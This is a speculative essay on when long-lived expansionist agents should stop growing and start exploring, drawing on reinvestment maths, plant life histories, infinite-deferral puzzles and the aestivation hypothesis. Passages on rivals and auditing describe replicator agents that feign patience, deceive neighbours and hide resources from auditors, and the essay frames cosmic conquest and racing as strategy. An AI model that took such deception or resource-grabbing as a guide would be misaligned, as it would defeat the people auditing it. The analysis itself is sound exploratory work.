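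A unit of output spent on exploration today yields one unit of exploration. If the agent reinvests that unit with s years left, the new stock produces 0.02 units a year, or 0.02 × s units by the end. Reinvesting is better while this total is more than 1, which is true until 50 years before the end. In general, an agent whose stock grows at a rate g should reinvest everything until the time left is 1/g, and then consume everything it produces. The agent in this example therefore starts exploring 50 years before the end, whether the whole period lasts a thousand years or a million.

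| Years before the end when exploration starts | Total exploration, compared with the best plan |
|---|---|
| 200 | 20% |
| 100 | 74% |
| 50 | 100% |
| 25 | 82% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 0 | 0% |

If the agent doesn't know the exact date, it should start when the expected time left falls to 50 years.

A pure replicator that kept reinvesting during those last 50 years would grow 2.7-fold while the agent's stock stayed the same. An agent that began the period with half of all resources would end it with 27 per cent. Losing that share does no harm if defence is much easier than attack. If it isn't, the agent may have to keep growing past the date when it would otherwise be best to stop.

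The rule also assumes that twice the output allows twice the exploration. Research in which each result depends on the last may gain little from an enormous stock used for only 50 years, so an agent that values such research should start earlier.

Growth in space would also slow down. If a frontier moves at a constant speed, the volume behind it grows with the cube of time, so its growth rate after t years is 3/t. An agent that had to choose between expanding and exploring would then switch to exploring when the time left was t/3. It would spend the last quarter of the whole period exploring, however long the period was.

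### Why some plants switch gradually

An annual plant faces a similar choice. It can use the energy its leaves capture to grow more leaves or to make seeds, and it dies at the end of the season. In simple models with a season of fixed length, the best plan is to grow without flowering and then switch suddenly to putting all its energy into seeds. Biologists call this switch "bang-bang".

King and Roughgarden (1982), in *Graded allocation between vegetative and reproductive growth for annual plants*, studied seasons of random length and found that the best plan includes a period of growing and making seeds at the same time. This gradual switch is best because descendants multiply from one season to the next. Uncertainty alone doesn't explain it, since a plant that maximised its average number of seeds could still switch suddenly.

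Suppose that long and short seasons are equally likely. A plant that flowers late leaves ten surviving offspring after a long season and none after a short one, while a plant that switches gradually leaves four after a long season and two after a short one. The late flowerer averages five offspring and the gradual plant three. But after one season of each kind, the gradual plant has eight descendants and the late flowerer has none. *Optimal reproductive efforts and the timing of reproduction* reports the same trade-off. Its gradual plan yields fewer seeds on average, but the yield varies less and the risk of extinction is lower. In a predictable environment, the best plan is again a sudden switch.

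A patient agent goes through only one season, so if it cares about the expected total amount of exploration, it can risk ending with none. A lineage of plants can't take that risk because it has to survive every season. But if the agent would much rather be sure of some exploration than gamble on a great deal, it has a reason to switch gradually.

Fox (1992) argues in *Annual Plant Life Histories and the Paradigm of Resource Allocation* that the sudden switch also depends on treating growth and reproduction as independent. Growth and exploration aren't fully independent either, since some discoveries make the factories work better.

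### Waiting without an end date

Suppose there is no final date, but each year the agent has a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. However long it has survived, it can expect another 100 years. It should start exploring when the expected time left falls to 50 years, but that never happens. The agent faces the same situation every year, so a good reason to wait today will still apply in every later year.

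In general, if the agent starts with K units, grows at a rate g, runs a yearly risk h of losing everything, and waits t years, its expected total exploration is:

K × (g/h) × e^((g − h)t)

If h is greater than g, the agent should start at once. If h is less than g, a longer wait always raises the expected total. The next table gives an example with 100 units, 2 per cent growth and a 1 per cent risk.

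| Years of waiting | Chance of surviving to start | Expected total exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 200 |
| 100 | 37% | 544 |
| 500 | 0.7% | about 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | about 4.4 million |
| For ever | 0% | 0 |

The expected total keeps rising as the wait gets longer because a tiny chance of survival is multiplied by an enormous stock. But an agent that always chooses the longer wait never explores anything.

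Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a similar problem that the philosopher John Pollock described in 1983. A bottle of EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever, so on any given day its owner would do better to wait, but an owner who always waits never drinks the wine. A charitable trust has the same difficulty if its investments grow faster than the poverty it exists to relieve.

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) discusses several such puzzles. In one, Donald Trump arrives in Purgatory, and God offers him two days in Heaven later if he first spends a day in Hell. God repeats the offer every evening. Each deal looks good, so Trump accepts them all and spends eternity in Hell.

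His mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. A patient agent that avoids this mistake can still have trouble deciding. If it expects its successors to start exploring next year, it should wait, because the output it reinvests will let them explore more. If it expects them to wait forever, it should start now. But its successors will face the same choice with the same figures, so it has reason to expect them to choose whatever it chooses, and that expectation makes the other option look better.

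### Ways to make the waiting end

The simplest remedy is to set a date in advance. There is no best date, since a later one always gives a higher expected total, but setting almost any date is better than setting none. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that in such cases we can say some options are better than others, but not which one is rational.

The agent also has to keep to the date. In another of their puzzles, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes, but she must leave the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many. She might plan to stop after a million. But once she has taken the millionth piece, one more would do no harm, and the same is true of every piece after that. She therefore needs to bind herself to her plan so that she can't revise it.

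The binding has to be very strong. If Eve had even a one-in-10-million chance of taking each later piece, independently of the others, she would almost certainly take infinitely many. A patient agent is in less danger than Eve, because a lapse after it has started exploring doesn't undo the exploration it has already done. But if it postpones its starting date every time the date arrives, it has no more protection than an agent with no starting date.

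Arntzenius and colleagues hold that agents that come to ruin because they can't bind themselves may still be perfectly rational. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues against excusing a decision rule in this way. They disagree about whether to blame the agent's reasoning or its circumstances. The deferral argument depends on the agent eventually exploring, so an agent that never started would be a counterexample even if it were perfectly rational.

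Setting a date to start pursuing curiosity doesn't affect how an agent competes until that date arrives. If it arrives before the race is over, the agent starts consuming while others are still competing. The race also favours later dates, because lineages that plan to stop later compete for longer. Hanson expects an intense colonisation race to weed out strategies that give up too easily, so the patient agents that survive could be the ones least inclined to stop competing. A rule such as "start when no unclaimed galaxy is within reach" would avoid stopping too early, but each probe would have to judge for itself whether the condition held.

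Another remedy is to consume a constant fraction of the stock each year. With 2 per cent growth and a 1 per cent risk, an agent that consumes 0.01 per cent a year certainly explores a little before disaster strikes. Its expected total consumption is infinite, because its stock grows faster than its chance of survival falls. But the same is true of any fraction up to 1 per cent, so the agent can't use expected totals to choose between them. In competition, an agent that consumes 0.01 per cent a year has 90 per cent as much stock as a pure replicator after a thousand years, but only 37 per cent after ten thousand.

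The agent would also stop waiting if there were a limit to the value it could get from exploration. Suppose, for simplicity, that it can spend its whole stock at once, and that spending x units achieves a fraction x/(x + M) of everything it could want. With the same growth and risk, it should spend when its stock reaches M. If it starts with 100 units and M is 1 million, it waits about 460 years and has a 1 per cent chance of surviving that long.

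This solution requires risk as well as a limit on value. If the agent were perfectly safe, a later date would always be slightly better, though the agent could get as close to the limit as it liked by choosing a late enough date. A limit also puts the agent at a competitive disadvantage, because it may stop growing once it has enough, even if its rivals don't. Arntzenius and colleagues regard requiring every rational agent to have such a limit as a last resort. A curious agent has a limit if it wants to know only a finite list of things, but perhaps not if it wants to discover as much mathematics as possible.

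Physical limits on growth may solve the problem without any of these remedies. Waiting longer is attractive only while the growth rate exceeds the risk. If the stock grows with the cube of time, its growth rate of 3/t eventually falls below any constant annual risk h, and the best time to start is after 3/h years. With a risk of one in a billion a year, this is 3 billion years, and the agent has a 5 per cent chance of lasting that long. An agent limited to the galaxies it can reach therefore has a best starting date, if it can estimate the risk and has no other reason to wait.

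### Waiting for one another

Rivals can keep an agent waiting even after it calculates that it should start pursuing its curiosity. If it stops arming itself before its neighbours do, they may attack. Each patient agent could therefore wait for the others to go first, although they would all prefer to start together.

Suppose exploring is worth 100 to an agent if every rival is peaceful, and nothing if any of them attacks. Staying armed and waiting is worth 20. The agent should start exploring only if it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that all its rivals are peaceful. If it is 95 per cent confident about each of them independently, that chance is 60 per cent with ten rivals but only 0.6 per cent with a hundred. With more than 31 rivals, it should keep waiting. Its rivals should also wait if they are equally unsure about it, so they could all be patient agents and still never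 explore.

These figures assume that a single attacker can ruin everyone. If owners can defend themselves with a small part of their resources, they can explore with the rest and needn't know what their neighbours want.

Until somebody starts spending, a pure replicator looks just like a patient agent. It can claim to be waiting too, agree to a common starting date, and keep growing when that date arrives. Its neighbours can therefore learn very little from its promises and past behaviour.

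Spending is better evidence, because an agent that uses 50 units to explore gets 50 units' worth of something it wants, while a replicator that copies it loses 50 units. The replicator would copy it only if it expected to gain more than 50 units from the deception. Many animals send signals that use up resources in this way, such as the peacock's tail. Bostrom considers whether play and art might survive among advanced agents for the same reason, but doubts it, because auditors who could inspect a mind directly would provide the same information using fewer resources. He compares this to lenders, who look at bank statements instead of expensive suits.

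Auditors of a patient agent would need to show that curiosity would control its resources once the race ended, that every probe and factory had the same goal, and that nobody could change that goal after the auditors left. Finding a description of curiosity in the agent's memory would not be enough. They would also need to find any resources the agent had hidden. Over long distances, the results might be out of date before anyone received them.

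Rivals who can't inspect one another could instead spend in matched stages. Each would use 1 per cent of its remaining resources for exploration, wait to see that the others had done the same, and then use another 1 per cent. An agent that cheated at any stage would be only about 1 per cent ahead. A replicator would gain little by taking part in order to cheat later, because it would lose resources at every stage for the chance of a very small lead.

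Each side would have spent half its resources after 69 stages and 90 per cent after about 230. Neighbours 10 light years apart would have to wait at least ten years at each stage for the light to arrive, so 230 stages would take about 2,300 years. Between the Milky Way and Andromeda, they would take 575 million years. That is still short compared with the time available, as long as nobody grows much between stages.

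The spending must also be visible and irreversible, which is awkward for curiosity because its tools can have military uses. A telescope can find targets, a survey fleet can carry weapons, and a computer that does pure mathematics can be reprogrammed to plan an attack. Agents could agree to begin with things that have no military use, such as huge musical archives that permanently use up matter and energy. An agent that cared only about astronomy might have to wait longer, or earn its neighbours' trust by spending resources on something it didn't want.

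### Inclinations that never get their turn

If a curious agent keeps its inclinations "perpetually suppressed", like some of the survivors in Bostrom's scenario, it builds and conquers exactly as a pure replicator would and never explores anything for its own sake. For someone who hoped the universe would contain exploration, the two agents lead to equally bad outcomes.

The agents still differ in what they would do if conditions changed. If exploration had a 1 per cent chance of becoming safe in each million years, the curious agent would have a 63 per cent chance of exploring within 100 million years, while a pure replicator would have no chance of doing so. The curious agent also has a reason to join agreements to slow the race, and might help bring about the conditions it is waiting for.

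This difference disappears if no change in circumstances would make the agent start. An agent that would find a reason to delay in every situation, however safe, has a description of curiosity in its memory but no tendency to act on it, so it would be a mistake to call it patient. An agent caught in the paradox of endless postponement is slightly different, because it would start if its growth fell below its risk. Whether its curiosity matters depends on how likely that is.

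The agent's own experience might matter too, if it has any. A conscious agent that always felt its curiosity and never satisfied it could be worse off than one that wanted only to grow. If it suppressed the feeling completely, it might not suffer, but it would get nothing from its curiosity either. Neither case is a success for the deferral argument.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest a reason to wait that is unrelated to rivals. Their aestivation hypothesis, named after the way some animals sleep through hot summers, is that astronomers may see no aliens because the aliens expanded early and then went to sleep until the universe is colder.

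The idea rests on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. This minimum is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the waste heat. Computers can avoid most erasures, but they still must erase some bits to correct errors. The radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero and will cool as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years, it will reach its lowest temperature, roughly 10^30 times colder than today, and each unit of energy could then erase up to 10^30 times as many bits. On these figures, the mass of the Earth could power more computation in the far future than the observable universe could today.

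An agent that explores mainly by thinking would therefore have a reason to keep waiting for more than a trillion years after the race was over. It could switch itself off to avoid experiencing the delay. Sandberg and colleagues add that an advanced civilisation would have seen most of what the present universe offers, and that automatic probes could keep exploring while it slept and report when it woke. This would be a better arrangement for an agent that wants to understand things than for one that wants to watch them happen.

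Waiting brings no further gain once the temperature reaches its minimum. Sandberg and colleagues point out that this avoids the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". A practical computer might stop benefiting much earlier, after about 270 billion years, when quantum effects replace heat as the main source of errors.

Even then, the agent shouldn't use its energy all at once, because computing warms the computer. As long as this heating determines the computer's temperature, an agent that uses energy 10,000 times more slowly gets ten times as much computation from the same supply.

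Such a long sleep is worthwhile only if it is extremely safe. Sandberg and colleagues' figures imply that the energy needed for an erasure falls by a factor of 2.7 about every 20 billion years. The gain from waiting therefore grows by about one part in 20 billion a year, and it would be cancelled if the yearly risk of losing everything were higher than that. With a yearly risk of one in a trillion, the agent would have a 25 per cent chance of waking at the end, and the gain would easily outweigh the risk. Sandberg and colleagues expect the sleepers to leave machines to stop invaders and younger civilisations from taking their resources, and to keep their own members from starting early.

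Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the argument is wrong about which resource is scarce. A computer needs somewhere to put entropy, or disorder, and the radiation in space is only one possible place. The universe is full of systems that haven't reached equilibrium, such as hot bodies near cold ones. A computer can use the temperature difference between them to erase bits and leave the entropy in the colder body. The number of bits it can erase this way depends on how far the two bodies are from equilibrium, not on the temperature of space, so it gains nothing by waiting for space to cool.

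They agree that an agent loses something if it releases waste heat into space while space is still warm. But it can avoid this until it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every difference in temperature and composition within it. Only then would it have a reason to wait for space to cool. Before that, it could enclose some of the radiation in a container and use it as another place to put disorder. The same reasoning applies to agents that want to make galaxy-scale art instead of computing.

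If Bennett and colleagues are right, a patient agent can explore first and sleep later, if at all. It would need computers that waste almost nothing and a way to keep their heat from escaping. But the cooling of space would make even inert matter worth claiming, which gives agents another reason to race. Bennett and colleagues don't know whether the remaining incentive to wait would survive in a more realistic model of the universe, because theirs omits, among other things, the limited amount of radiation in any region.
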